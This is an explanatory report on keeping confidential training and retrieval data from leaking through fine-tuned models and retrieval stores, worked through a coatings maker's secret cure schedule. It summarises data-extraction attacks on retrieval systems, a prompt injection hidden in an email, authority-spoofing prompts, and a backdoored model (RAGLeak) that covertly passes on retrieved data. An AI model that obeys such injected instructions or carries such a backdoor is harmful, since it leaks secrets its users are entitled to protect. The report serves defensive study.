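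δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^(39ε)) = δ × (e^(40ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

At an epsilon of 0.1, this is about 510δ. At an epsilon of 8, it is far above 1 for any realistic δ, so the guarantee rules out no outcome, because no probability can exceed 1.

Suppose that an assistant trained without the forty records would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the whole schedule when someone asks about pinholes. With the forty records, an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001, the most the guarantee allows is

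55 × 0.000001 + 510 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from delta, so the company would need a much smaller delta, perhaps one in a billion. Even then, an attacker could ask many times. Over 40,000 questions, an assistant that had never seen the schedule would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Multiplying that by 55 gives more than 100 per cent, so the guarantee would no longer rule anything out.

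These are upper limits, and the real leak could be much smaller. An attacker who received 40,000 answers would still have to work out which one was right. But a firm that accepts lower accuracy to use DP usually does so to get a guarantee, and for this secret the guarantee is weak at a per-record epsilon of 0.1 and meaningless at 8. To hold the whole group to an epsilon of 1, the coatings maker would have to train at 0.025 per record, a quarter of the level at which the dialogue model had lost all its improvement.

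### Why common patterns get through

This weakness follows from DP's purpose. Computer scientists developed it so that organisations could publish facts about a population without exposing the individuals in it. For example, DP lets a medical study report that smoking causes cancer while protecting each patient's record, because the study should reach the same conclusion whether or not any one patient takes part.

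Clipping and noise can hide what a language model learns from a single record while leaving a pattern shared by many records detectable. Suppose an update uses all 8,000 records, with a clipping limit of 1 and noise that is typically about 10. A single record can shift the total by at most 1, which is much smaller than the noise. Forty records that give the same temperatures can together shift it by up to 40, four times the noise. Differences in their wording matter less, because their gradients all move the model towards the same numbers.

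Differential privacy (DP) distinguishes rare information from common information, but the coatings maker needs a method that can tell which information is secret. A company's secrets are often common patterns in its data. A cure schedule that works will appear in more batch records every month, which makes it easier for the model to learn. Meanwhile, DP may hide a harmless fact that appears only once, such as the part number for a rare oven fan, even though a technician might badly need it.

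Likewise, a model trained with DP should still learn a rule like Brown's three-week failure warning if hundreds of records support it. It should also learn the share of complaints about pinholes, which property inference can estimate.

### Protecting a whole project

A firm can choose a larger unit of protection than a single record. If the coatings maker treated all the documents from one project as a unit, the software would clip their combined gradient, and the guarantee would limit the effect of including the whole project in training. If the two-year trial project contained all forty records, a guarantee with an epsilon of 0.1 would apply to the whole schedule.

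Group protection increases the noise relative to what the model can learn. Suppose the 8,000 records come from 200 projects and each project is protected as a group. The software then adds up 200 clipped gradients instead of 8,000, with the same amount of noise, so the noise is 40 times as large relative to the gradients' maximum possible sum. Bhatt and colleagues consider this kind of protection impractical and argue for restricting who can use the model instead.

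Deciding how to group the records is also difficult. The engineers first recorded the schedule in the trial project, but they may have repeated it in replies to complaints and in production logs. If each project has an epsilon of 0.1 and the schedule appears in six projects, the epsilon for the six together is 0.6, which is still a fairly strong guarantee. If the records were grouped by author instead and all fourteen process engineers had written about the schedule, epsilon would rise to 1.4 and the protection would be weaker.

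For a secret the company has already identified, deleting the forty records is simpler and gives stronger protection. The model then can't depend on them, which DP can't guarantee at any positive epsilon, and it can learn normally from the other 7,960. Other records may still contain parts of the schedule, but those would be hard to protect with DP too. A large unit of protection makes more sense for secrets the company hasn't noticed, provided each one stays within a single project.

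In both cases, the assistant can no longer provide the remedy. If training with and without the trial project produces nearly the same model, the model can't give technicians advice found only in that project.

### Combining two models

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (ICML 2026) proposes SCP-Δr, a method that limits leakage without adding noise. It trains two models on different records and lets the assistant favour a word only as much as both models do. A secret that appears in only one model's training records should then have little influence on the answer.

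The firm first divides its records into two halves and fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each. Whenever the assistant has to choose a token, the software does the following:

1. It converts each model's probabilities into relative probabilities, by dividing them by their geometric mean across the whole vocabulary.
2. In each model, it keeps the ten tokens that contribute most to the difference from the base model. It resets all the others to the base model's values, apart from a small rescaling.
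3. For each token, it takes the smaller of the two models' values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

An example from the paper shows why the first step matters. Suppose the next token must be one of ten digits. Model A was trained on a record that contains the secret digit, and it gives that digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Model B was not trained on that record and gives every digit 0.10.

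| | Secret digit | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Smaller of the two relative probabilities, rescaled | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Taking the smaller ordinary probability for each digit gives 0.10 for the secret digit and 0.01 for each of the others. These add up to only 0.19, so rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the secret digit's probability to 0.53. This happens because Model A's high probability for the secret digit left little for the others.

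Using relative probabilities, which divide each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities, corrects for this. Model A's geometric mean is about 0.0157, so its relative values are 58 for the secret digit and 0.64 for each of the others. Model B's are all 1. Taking the smaller of the two models' values for each digit gives 1 for the secret digit and 0.64 for each of the others. After rescaling, the secret digit has a probability of 0.15, not far above the 0.10 of a blind guess.

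This example leaves out the second step, which is useful with a real vocabulary of around 32,000 tokens. Fine-tuning slightly changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens that have little to do with the answer, and these small changes add up to a large formal difference between the two models. The second step resets them, which makes the mathematical bound much tighter. On 99 per cent of the prompts in one test, the combined model could raise a token's relative probability by at most 0.4 per cent above its value in either model after the second step.

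The researchers tested SCP-Δr with 3,000 training examples in each half. They made 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation, except in the test with planted phrases, where they made five. The table compares one unprotected model with the combined one. The last column shows how well the same attacks did on material not in the training data.

| Attack | Unprotected | SCP-Δr | Material not in training |
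|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of planted three-word phrases | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten-digit ID numbers recovered in full | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost none |
| Next token of a maths abstract guessed correctly | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token of a story guessed correctly | 92% | 60% | 45% |
| Next token of a computer program guessed correctly | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a cure schedule, which is also a short string that nobody could guess from the surrounding words. SCP-Δr hid such strings almost completely. It was less effective for ordinary text, where the attacker still guessed noticeably more tokens from training documents than from new ones.

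The method reduced accuracy little, if at all. The combined model correctly predicted 50 per cent of the tokens in new maths abstracts, compared with 47 per cent for the unprotected model, and it also did slightly better on stories and code. But the unprotected model had trained on only one of the halves. A firm would want to compare the combined model with a single model trained on all its records, which might well do better. The assistant has to run three models for every token, although they can run in parallel.

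### When both halves contain the secret

The formal protection assumes that, for any sensitive example, at least one of the two models did not train on it or on anything with the same meaning. The tests met this condition because the researchers put every copy of a planted phrase in the same half.

The coatings maker would not meet this requirement by dividing its records at random, because the chance that all forty statements of the schedule would land in the same half is 2 × (1/2)^40, or about 1 in 550 billion. In practice, each model would train on roughly twenty of them. If both models then gave the secret digit a probability of 0.91, the smaller value would also be 0.91, so combining the models would not protect the digit. The second step would not help either, because it keeps the tokens whose probability rose most in fine-tuning, including the secret digit.

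The paper cites earlier work in which similar methods gave comparable protection even when the two halves overlapped by up to 33 per cent. This is encouraging for a firm with a few duplicates in its data, but less so for a secret that both models have learned well, because a good average across a dataset can hide a few passages that leak badly.

One remedy the paper suggests is to place records with similar meanings in the same half. The coatings maker could put all its notes on galvanised steel together without knowing exactly which were secret. This gives SCP-Δr an advantage over deletion, because it could also protect a secret the company had overlooked. But the assistant would then be unlikely to recommend the two-stage cure, for the same reason as with project-level DP.

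SCP-Δr also protects the schedule only when people can see nothing but the two models' combined answers. Someone who stole the fine-tuned models could directly question the one trained on the schedule, which has no protection of its own. DP does not have this weakness, because it limits what goes into the weights.

### Changes to the data and the loss

Firms often use simpler methods that carry no mathematical guarantee, such as deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training. Deduplication should help where the same text occurs many times, since the Enron models revealed phone numbers much more often when they came from repeated emails. But the engineers described the cure schedule in their own words, so software that looks for identical passages would leave most of the forty records in place. Software that compared meanings might find them, but if all but one were deleted,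 the assistant would also learn the remedy less well.

Scrubbing removes sensitive details, usually names and other personal information. It works only on details the software can recognise as sensitive, and "135 °C" looks like any other oven setting. The surrounding text can also reveal what was removed. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites research in which attackers reconstructed redacted information from its context with high accuracy. If the coatings maker scrubbed the first baking time from a note but left the second time and the total of 23 minutes, a reader could find the missing nine minutes by subtraction.

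A third option is to change the training loss. Goldfish loss, for example, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model never learns to predict them from the preceding words. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each missing token and is likely to diverge from the original. This reduces word-for-word copying but is much less effective at preventing leakage of a fact that appears in many wordings. If training left out a quarter of the tokens at random, the model would still learn to predict the first temperature from about thirty of the forty records.

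The coatings maker could instead leave the schedule's temperatures and times out of the loss every time they appear. The assistant would then learn that engineers recommend a cooler first stage for galvanised steel, but not how cool or how long. If a technician asked about pinholes, it might make up a plausible number, and the technician would have no way of knowing that it was a guess.

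## Is confidential material safer in a retrieval store than in the weights?

Confidential material is safer in a retrieval store if the system checks who is asking before it fetches anything. Without that check, a store can leak more than a fine-tuned model, because the model receives the original document and can copy from it.

### How a question reaches a document

A typical retrieval system prepares its documents in the first two steps below and repeats the other four for every question.

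1. Software splits each document into passages. A trial report at the coatings maker might become four. Each passage needs its own copy of the report's access control list (ACL), the list of people or groups who may open it, because the passage with the oven temperatures may not include the page marked "confidential".
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores these in an index.
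3. When someone asks a question, the system looks up who they are and rules out every passage they may not open.
4. It turns the question into a vector too, and fetches the few permitted passages whose vectors are closest to it.
5. It puts those passages in the model's prompt, along with the question.
6. The model writes an answer from the prompt.

A common measure of closeness in step 4 is the cosine similarity of the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

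similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a question about pinholes might be (0.8, 0.6), the trial report (0.6, 0.8) and a safety notice (−0.6, 0.8). Because all three have a length of 1, the report scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the notice scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the system fetches the report.

### What separation gains

A retrieval store keeps the cure schedule in separate documents, so the coatings maker can withhold it from technicians or delete it. Neither is simple once the schedule is in a model's weights. Engineers who improve the schedule can replace the old document without retraining the model. The system can also log which passages it retrieves for each user, so after a leak the company could list every account that received the schedule.

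*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) recommends retrieval for similar reasons when a body of knowledge is large, changes often or needs traceable sources.

### Repeating the fetched passages

A fine-tuned model has to reconstruct a record from its weights and may get a digit wrong, whereas a model with the record in its prompt only has to copy it. Zeng and colleagues exploited this in their 2024 study *The Good and the Bad* by asking the model to repeat all the context.

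That attack still works on some recent models. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested it and five others on stores of scientific, medical, financial and company documents, using 200 queries per attack. The table shows how much the attacks extracted from a store of Enron emails. A score of 100 per cent would mean that every query revealed a full set of passages that no earlier query had revealed.

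| Model | Attack from the 2024 study | Most effective of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 64.4% |

Each attack query has one part that steers the search towards new passages and another that tells the model to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues found that the overall leak is roughly the share of possible passages that the searches reach, multiplied by the share of queries that make the model repeat some of what it fetched. In the best attack on Gemini-3-flash, the searches reached 88.4 per cent of the possible passages and every query succeeded, so the predicted leak was 88.4 per cent. The same attack on DeepSeek-V3 reached 75.4 per cent of the passages, but only 12 per cent of the queries succeeded. The predicted leak was 9 per cent and the measured leak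 was 6.8 per cent.

Models that follow instructions better tended to leak more, as did systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved text. A firm wants both qualities in a troubleshooting assistant.

These attacks also need few queries. If the coatings maker's system fetched five passages per question, an attack as effective as the one on Gemini-3-flash would collect about 880 passages with 200 queries. Furukawa and Oprea's poisoning attack on fine-tuned models needed 40,000 responses to recover about 445 records.

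However, the systems that Zhang and colleagues describe do not check permissions. In a store with a working permission check, someone with a technician's account could extract only what technicians may already open. The results are therefore a warning mainly for firms that put all their documents in one store and let every user search all of it.

### Filters on questions and answers

Screening out suspicious questions may not be an adequate substitute for permissions. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a second model screened each query for bad intent, which cut leakage from most of the attacks to below 1 per cent. When they disguised the request to copy as a harmless-looking task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6 per cent with the screen still on. Blocking answers that closely resembled the fetched text brought the worst case down to 30 per cent.

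An attacker can also avoid suspicious instructions. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks against four defences. One attack, IKEA, asks ordinary questions about the subject, and query screening was ineffective against it. The answers it collects are mostly paraphrases, so it scores lower on measures of copied text, but they could still reveal the cure schedule.

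Refusing to fetch passages with a similarity below 0.5 stopped nearly all the attacks Qi and colleagues tried, but the system also missed many passages that users needed. Other defences also make the system less useful or stop only some of the leaks. Summarising the passages first reduced leakage in Zhang and colleagues' tests but made the answers less faithful to the documents. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) reduced leaks from 264 to 127 in one medical test by changing how the model generates its answer.

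The form of the stored text also affects how much leaks. Qi and colleagues found that attackers extracted the least from overlapping passages of fixed length, which break up the text, and the most per token from a store of short linked facts. An entry such as "galvanised steel, first stage, 135 °C" would be as useful to an attacker as to the coatings maker's assistant.

A retrieval store also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier of the base model. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a backdoored model that passes on whatever the system retrieves, in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. In one example, a user asked only for the dates of a golf tournament. The retrieved email also contained a postal address and several phone numbers, and the attacker recovered most of the email, with a few wrong characters.

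### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference can be easier against a retrieval store than against a model's weights. Du and colleagues explain that a prompt holds only a few private examples, so each one strongly affects the output, whereas a training record is one of thousands.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, built an attack that uses only the text of the answers, but the attacker must already have the document. A language model writes five questions about different parts of the document, and the attacker puts a short summary of it before each question to help the search find it. Another model then checks whether the document supports any statement in each answer. An answer with a supported statement scores 1, a refusal such as "I don't know" scores −1, and the document's score is the average over the five questions.

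Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three collections of scientific and medical papers, each with 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the attack identified between 30.6 and 90.6 per cent of the stored documents, depending on the collection and the model. Attacks on LoRA adapters usually find fewer than one in five at that false-alarm rate, and most need token probabilities. At the 90.6 per cent identification rate, a rival who thought it 50 per cent likely that the coatings maker held a certain trial report could become 99 per cent sure after five questions.

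The questions are also hard to detect. GPT-4 classified only about 6 per cent of them as attacks, and a detector that caught more of them also flagged up to 88 per cent of harmless queries.

The rival's result might be less reliable at the coatings maker, whose documents resemble one another more than research papers do. Forty notes on the same cure schedule would support many of the same statements, so the attack might flag a report that the company does not have because it has a similar one. A permission check would also help, since the system would not fetch the report for an outsider. But the assistant must then reply as if the report did not exist, because telling the user that they lack permission to see the relevant file would confirm that the company has it.

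### When the reply goes to someone else

Checking the permissions of the person who asks is not enough to prevent leaks if someone else will read the answer. Bhatt and colleagues describe an email assistant that helps Alice reply to Bob. Alice is allowed to open all her own files, so the assistant searches them and puts what it finds in the draft. Bob can hide an instruction in his email that makes the assistant look up a confidential figure. The figure could appear in the draft disguised as an ordinary detail, such as a meeting date, so Alice might approve it without noticing. The same can happen in a shared document if Alice asks an assistant to improve text that Bob will read.

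The coatings maker could disclose its schedule this way without any attacker. A customer writes to one of the fourteen engineers about pinholes on galvanised brackets, and the engineer asks the assistant to draft a reply. The engineer has clearance, so the system fetches the trial report, and the draft recommends 135 °C for nine minutes. A busy engineer might well send it without removing those figures.

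Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system should use a document only if everyone who will see the result may open it. If R is the set of people in the exchange, including the person asking, the system may fetch document d only when

R ⊆ ACL(d)

When the customer is in R, the trial report fails the test. If the engineer will review the draft, the assistant can ask for explicit consent to use the report. If the assistant sends replies without review, it must leave the report out. The rule also applies to any fine-tuned model in the system. If no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in the exchange, the assistant has to use a general public model instead.

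This makes the assistant less helpful with outside correspondence, since customers are allowed to open very few internal files. It also depends on the lists being correct. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Mistakenly giving people access to a file may do little harm while nobody knows the file exists, but an assistant that searches everything a user is allowed to open will find it.

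Conversation history needs the same check. If an engineer uses a shared terminal to ask about pinholes and then walks away, the schedule stays in the history, and the system sends it to the model with the next technician's question. The system should start a new conversation for each user.

### What stays in the weights

If a firm has already fine-tuned a model on its secrets, adding a retrieval store reduces leakage from the weights but doesn't eliminate it. Zeng and colleagues gave a model passages from Wikipedia and tried to extract Enron email addresses that it had memorised in training. With the passages, one attack recovered 2 addresses, down from 245. Another attack, which supplied the start of an email, succeeded 70 times, down from 213.

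Those tests used single questions. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested three open models trained on the Enron emails in ten-turn conversations. It counted a contact detail as leaked only if the detail appeared nowhere in the prompt. Retrieval cut the leak by 74 to 83 per cent when the system kept no earlier exchanges, but by only 26 to 38 per cent when it kept the whole conversation. When the system kept just the previous exchange, the leak was about as large as with the full history.

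Much of the protection seems to come from filling the prompt with other text. Random passages of the same length produced nearly all of the reduction when the system kept no conversation history, and roughly half to three-quarters when it kept the full history. The models were fairly small and had memorised the details in pretraining, so the percentages may differ for a fine-tuned assistant. But a company that tests its assistant with single questions could easily underestimate what a long conversation would reveal.

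### Which method gives better answers

Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds domain knowledge in a model more effectively than retrieval, which they see as a complement. They cite Balaguer and colleagues' 2024 study of agricultural questions. But *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study got its best results by combining the two methods, which is weaker support for the claim that fine-tuning is more effective.

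Sturm and colleagues, from BMW and two Munich universities, ran the test closest to the coatings maker's situation. They used 3,456 passages from BMW's internal tickets about vehicle faults, full of part numbers, error codes and abbreviations, and 2,168 passages from car manuals. They fine-tuned GPT and Llama models on more than 10,000 questions and answers from each set, then asked new questions. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the fault tickets, the fine-tuned models were wrong so often that using them cost more than having a person find the answer, counting the time people spent checking and correcting the models' answers.

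The design may favour retrieval because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single passage, so there was always one passage to find. The test did not cover rules that emerge only from many tickets, such as Brown's three-week failure warning. A system that fetches five or ten passages can't detect a pattern spread over hundreds.

A study of 3D printing with polymer composites supports the same conclusion. In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing*, Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model 200 questions written by specialists. Engineers judged the answers with retrieval more accurate than the original model's in 75.5 per cent of cases, while the fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate in only 5.6 per cent. This is evidence against one kind of fine-tuning, since the researchers trained on raw text from papers and manuals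 rather than on questions and answers.

Fine-tuning can outperform retrieval, but it takes far more effort. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a large model rewrite source documents as hundreds of millions of tokens of new documents, questions and answers. Smaller models trained on this material beat retrieval in five of six tests, by an average of 2.6 per cent, and combining the two methods beat retrieval alone by 9.1 per cent. They estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 100 times as much synthetic text as original text just to match retrieval.

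This is expensive and gains only a few per cent. It probably also makes leakage worse, because the models in O'Neill and colleagues' tests learned facts better when the wording varied.

### Dividing the coatings maker's records

The coatings maker can use both fine-tuning and a retrieval store, since they have different strengths. *T-RAG* (2024), which describes building an assistant for an organisation, notes that fine-tuning can match the organisation's writing style and tone, while a store is easier to keep up to date.

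The company could therefore train an adapter on a few hundred routine replies that show how its engineers write, with the fault first, then the likely cause, the checks and the remedy. It should leave out the forty records and replace oven settings with placeholders in the replies it does use, because the model would learn the replies' facts along with their style. The forty records would go in the store, with an ACL that names the fourteen engineers.

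An engineer who asks about pinholes would then get the two temperatures and times, with the number of the record they came from. If a technician asks, the system would find only the data sheet's single temperature. A model that has learned to end every reply with a remedy might then invent a schedule, so some training examples should refer the technician to an engineer.

Management wanted all 600 employees to benefit, but under this arrangement 586 of them can't get the remedy. The company could clear more people, or write a separate instruction telling technicians to select a numbered oven programme for galvanised steel. The assistant could give that instruction to anyone on the shop floor without revealing the settings, though a technician at the oven might still read them off the display.

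If no single record contains a rule, an engineer would have to work it out and write it down before the retrieval store could supply it. That takes effort, but the rule would then have its own access control list, and the company could identify it precisely if it ever had to sue.

### How logs carry secrets back into the weights

The division fails if the company later trains on the assistant's conversations. Suppose each of the fourteen engineers asks about galvanised steel twice a week for 50 weeks. The logs will contain 1,400 answers with the cure schedule, 35 times the number of records the company kept out of training. If the company then fine-tunes the assistant on these logs, the schedule will enter the weights, where the store's ACLs don't apply.

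An outside provider could do the same with its customers' logs. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) point out in *Behavioral Canaries* that major providers say they do not train on such data by default, especially for business customers, but that outsiders have no reliable way to check. The Google researchers propose a test for reinforcement learning, in which a provider adjusts a model according to ratings of its answers. The customer plants a rare marker in some documents and gives high ratings to answers that respond to it in an odd style, such as with a string of emojis. If the provider trains on the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when the marker appears.

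In simulations where 1 per cent of the training examples contained the marker, the test detected 60 to 67 per cent of the models that had trained on the marked documents and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of those that had not. Few customers produce that large a share of a provider's training examples. The test also requires access to token probabilities. A firm could use a positive result to justify asking questions, but it would be weak evidence in court.

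Chen and colleagues treat a provider as compliant if it removes the fetched documents and trains only on the questions, answers and ratings. That would not protect the coatings maker, because the engineers' answers also state the schedule. It would be safer for every conversation to inherit the access control lists of all the documents the system fetched for it. The company could then exclude from training any conversation that drew on the forty records, and delete those conversations when it deletes the records.

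## Can access control be enforced on a fine-tuned model?

A firm can enforce access control on a fine-tuned model by restricting who may use it, but it can't rely on training the model to answer only authorized users. Under the strictest approach, only people who may open every document in the training data can use the model. Other methods let everyone share one model and try to make it withhold some answers from some users. In published tests, all of these shared-model methods leaked at least occasionally, and some leaked often.

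### One set of weights, many permissions

When a technician at the coatings maker tries to open one of the forty records with the cure schedule, the file system checks the record's ACL and denies access. A fine-tuned model has no separate records to check, because training on all 8,000 changed the same set of weights. If the company gives the model to all 600 employees, the ACLs no longer separate the information each employee can reach.

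Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a simple rule to prevent this. If a firm fine-tuned a model on a set of documents D, a person u may use the model only when

u ∈ ACL(d) for every document d in D

The rule works even if the model reproduces all of its training data, because users are already allowed to read that data. Unlike differential privacy, it therefore protects a secret equally well whether the secret appears in one record or forty.

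A firm can first decide who will use the model or which documents to train it on, and that choice limits the other. The coatings maker must leave the forty records out of training if it wants all 600 employees to use the assistant, or restrict the assistant to the fourteen process engineers if it wants to train on all 8,000.

### Finding the largest block

A firm with no fixed preference has to find a compromise between the two. Suppose a small firm has four documents and three groups of staff, with these permissions:

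| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sales | Yes | No | No | No |

A model obeys the rule if every group that uses it has a "yes" for every document it was trained on. In the table, such a choice is a complete block of rows and columns with no "no" in it. Mathematicians call this a biclique. The firm has three main options:

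| Who may use the model | Training documents | Size of block |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists, engineers and sales | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Chemists and engineers | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Chemists | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

With the largest block, chemists and engineers share a model trained on documents 1 to 3. The model leaves out document 4, even though the chemists are allowed to read it, and the sales staff cannot use the model.

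In a large firm, finding the largest block is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take the ACL of one document.
2. Collect all the documents that everyone on that list may open.
3. Add anyone else who may open all of those documents.
4. Multiply the number of users or groups by the number of documents.
5. Repeat this for every different ACL in the firm, and keep the largest block.

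The shortcut works well if a few access lists govern most of the firm's documents, which Bhatt and colleagues say is common. It can fail when people share files individually. Suppose three files are each open to the same two managers and a different technician. The managers and the three files form a block of six person-file pairs. But no file's access list contains only the two managers, so the shortcut never tries those two together, and the largest block it finds is one file with three people.

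The best block also depends on whether the firm counts groups or people. If the small firm has 4 chemists, 14 engineers and 40 sales staff, counting people gives document 1 a block of 58 and documents 1 to 3 a block of only 54. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that firms could give more weight to important users or documents.

The coatings maker would need such weights. If all 600 employees may open the other 7,960 records, that block contains 4,776,000 permissions, compared with 112,000 for the block of fourteen engineers and all 8,000 records. The search would choose the larger block, which leaves out the cure schedule. That would be safe, but the number of permissions in a block is a poor measure of how useful its documents are.

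### What the rule costs

The company could recover what it lost by training a second model on all 8,000 records and letting only the engineers use it. It would then have to test and update both models and keep them apart. A firm could even train a separate model for every employee, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive.

Permissions also change after training. If a process engineer moves to the sales department, the company can quickly remove them from forty ACLs, but it must also remember to revoke their access to the engineers' model. If it makes a document confidential that was once open to everyone, it has to withdraw the model from everyone who lost access to the document, or retrain without it. A new engineer who lacks permission for one of the 8,000 records can't use the model at all.

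The rule also depends on correct ACLs, as permission checks in retrieval do. If a confidential folder were left open to all staff by mistake, the search would treat it as suitable for everyone. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge both problems but leave them to future work.

### The rule in Microsoft's product

Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning models on a firm's own files, is designed to limit each model to staff who can open the files it was trained on. According to Microsoft's instructions, the person building a model first chooses which groups of staff will use it. The software leaves out any files that those groups can't open, and suggests other groups that would let it include more files. Only members of the chosen groups can use the finished model.

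The protection is weaker after training. Microsoft's admin guide explains that the software copies the chosen files and records their access control lists at the time of tuning. The copy doesn't change when the originals do, and the firm's retention and data loss prevention policies for the originals don't apply to it. The owner of a tuned agent (an assistant built on the model) can change who may use it at any time. The guide doesn't mention a check on whether new users may open the training files. If the software makes no such check, an owner could share the agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to open those files.

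Microsoft's product overview states that tuned agents return only information that users are authorised to access. That can be true only while the recorded ACLs are still correct. Microsoft's FAQ is more cautious and more useful, recommending that each model be treated as a copy of its training data because deleting or changing the original files does not change the model.

One passage in the admin guide says that switching tuning off stops people from using tuned agents, while others say that existing agents keep working. A firm that discovers a leak should therefore block or delete the agent itself. Deleting it also deletes the fine-tuned model and the copied files.

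The coatings maker is too small to use the service, which the guide limits to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reposts a Microsoft notice, reports that tuning in its earlier form would stop by 20 August 2026 and move to another tool, Copilot Studio, with general availability planned for December. Existing agents would keep working. In June, Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a further service that applies reinforcement learning to a firm's own data and processes. A firm considering either service should check how it handles permissions that change after training, rather than rely on the older guide.

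### A separate adapter for each group

A firm can avoid some of the rule's drawbacks by training several adapters for one base model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects that do this. Permissioned LLMs (2025) groups records that require the same credentials into domains and adapts the model to each domain with methods such as LoRA. AdapterSwap trains an adapter for each access level, then selects and combines those the user is allowed to use.

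The small firm could train one adapter on document 1, another on documents 2 and 3, and a third on document 4. Sales staff would get the first, engineers the first two, and chemists all three. This uses all eight permissions in the table, whereas the largest block uses only six. A simple way to combine two adapters is to add both to the base model's weights, so engineers would use a model with weights W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

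The all-documents rule still applies to each adapter. Ordinary login software controls which adapters are loaded, so a hostile prompt can't change the selection. If the adapter trained on the forty records isn't loaded, a technician can't extract information from those records through the assistant.

This approach can require many adapters. Three groups can produce seven different access lists and ten can produce 1,023, although most firms would use far fewer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that training several adapters is expensive and makes changes in permissions hard to handle. They are promoting a rival method, but their objection is reasonable. Splitting the data may also make the answers worse. An adapter trained on forty records has little to learn from, and if a pattern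 appears only when two adapters' records are read together, neither adapter is likely to learn it.

### Teaching one model to refuse

Almheiri and colleagues tried to avoid separate adapters by training a single model to respond according to the user's role. Software puts the role in front of each question, and the model learns to answer some roles and refuse others. They created datasets for organisations with twenty roles and trained each model on 6,000 examples, about half of them refusals.

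Models that answered or refused directly let through 24 to 50 per cent of unauthorised requests. Models that only decided whether to allow a request were more accurate. The best were right 89 to 90 per cent of the time, but still allowed 19 to 25 per cent of unauthorised requests.

The models detected nearly all the roles that didn't exist in the organisation. They were less reliable when real employees asked for something outside their role, or when role labels were badly formatted, such as "01.02" instead of "1.2". Models that answered directly refused only 40 to 67 per cent of the requests with badly formatted labels. An ordinary access system would reject any label not on its list.

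Almheiri and colleagues also tested hostile prompts, such as ones that falsely claimed the chief executive's authority. One model resisted 70 per cent of them. Training it on similar prompts raised this to 87 per cent, so 13 per cent still worked. If each attempt had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten different prompts would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

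*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) found that learned refusals may not transfer well to new data. The tests used questions about databases in which each role could see only certain tables and columns. A Mistral model with a LoRA adapter correctly refused 93 per cent of forbidden requests on databases like those in its training data. On a different, more complex set of databases, it refused 81 per cent of forbidden requests, and 44 per cent of all its refusals were of requests that should have been allowed.

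Having a second model check each database query was more reliable on the unfamiliar set. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the system refused 95 per cent of forbidden requests, but 22 per cent of its refusals were wrong. All the methods did worse when the access rules were long and detailed.

Klisura and colleagues worked out the correct decisions with ordinary software that compared each query with the list of permitted tables and columns. A firm could protect a database with the same kind of software, which would make no mistakes as long as the list was right. The software can't check a fine-tuned model's answer about pinholes this way, because the answer doesn't name a table or file to look up.

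### Steering the model's activations

Other methods change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes in its intermediate layers while it processes a prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that the same question produces noticeably different activations when the prompt gives the user different permissions. Their method, AAAC, uses this difference without any further training:

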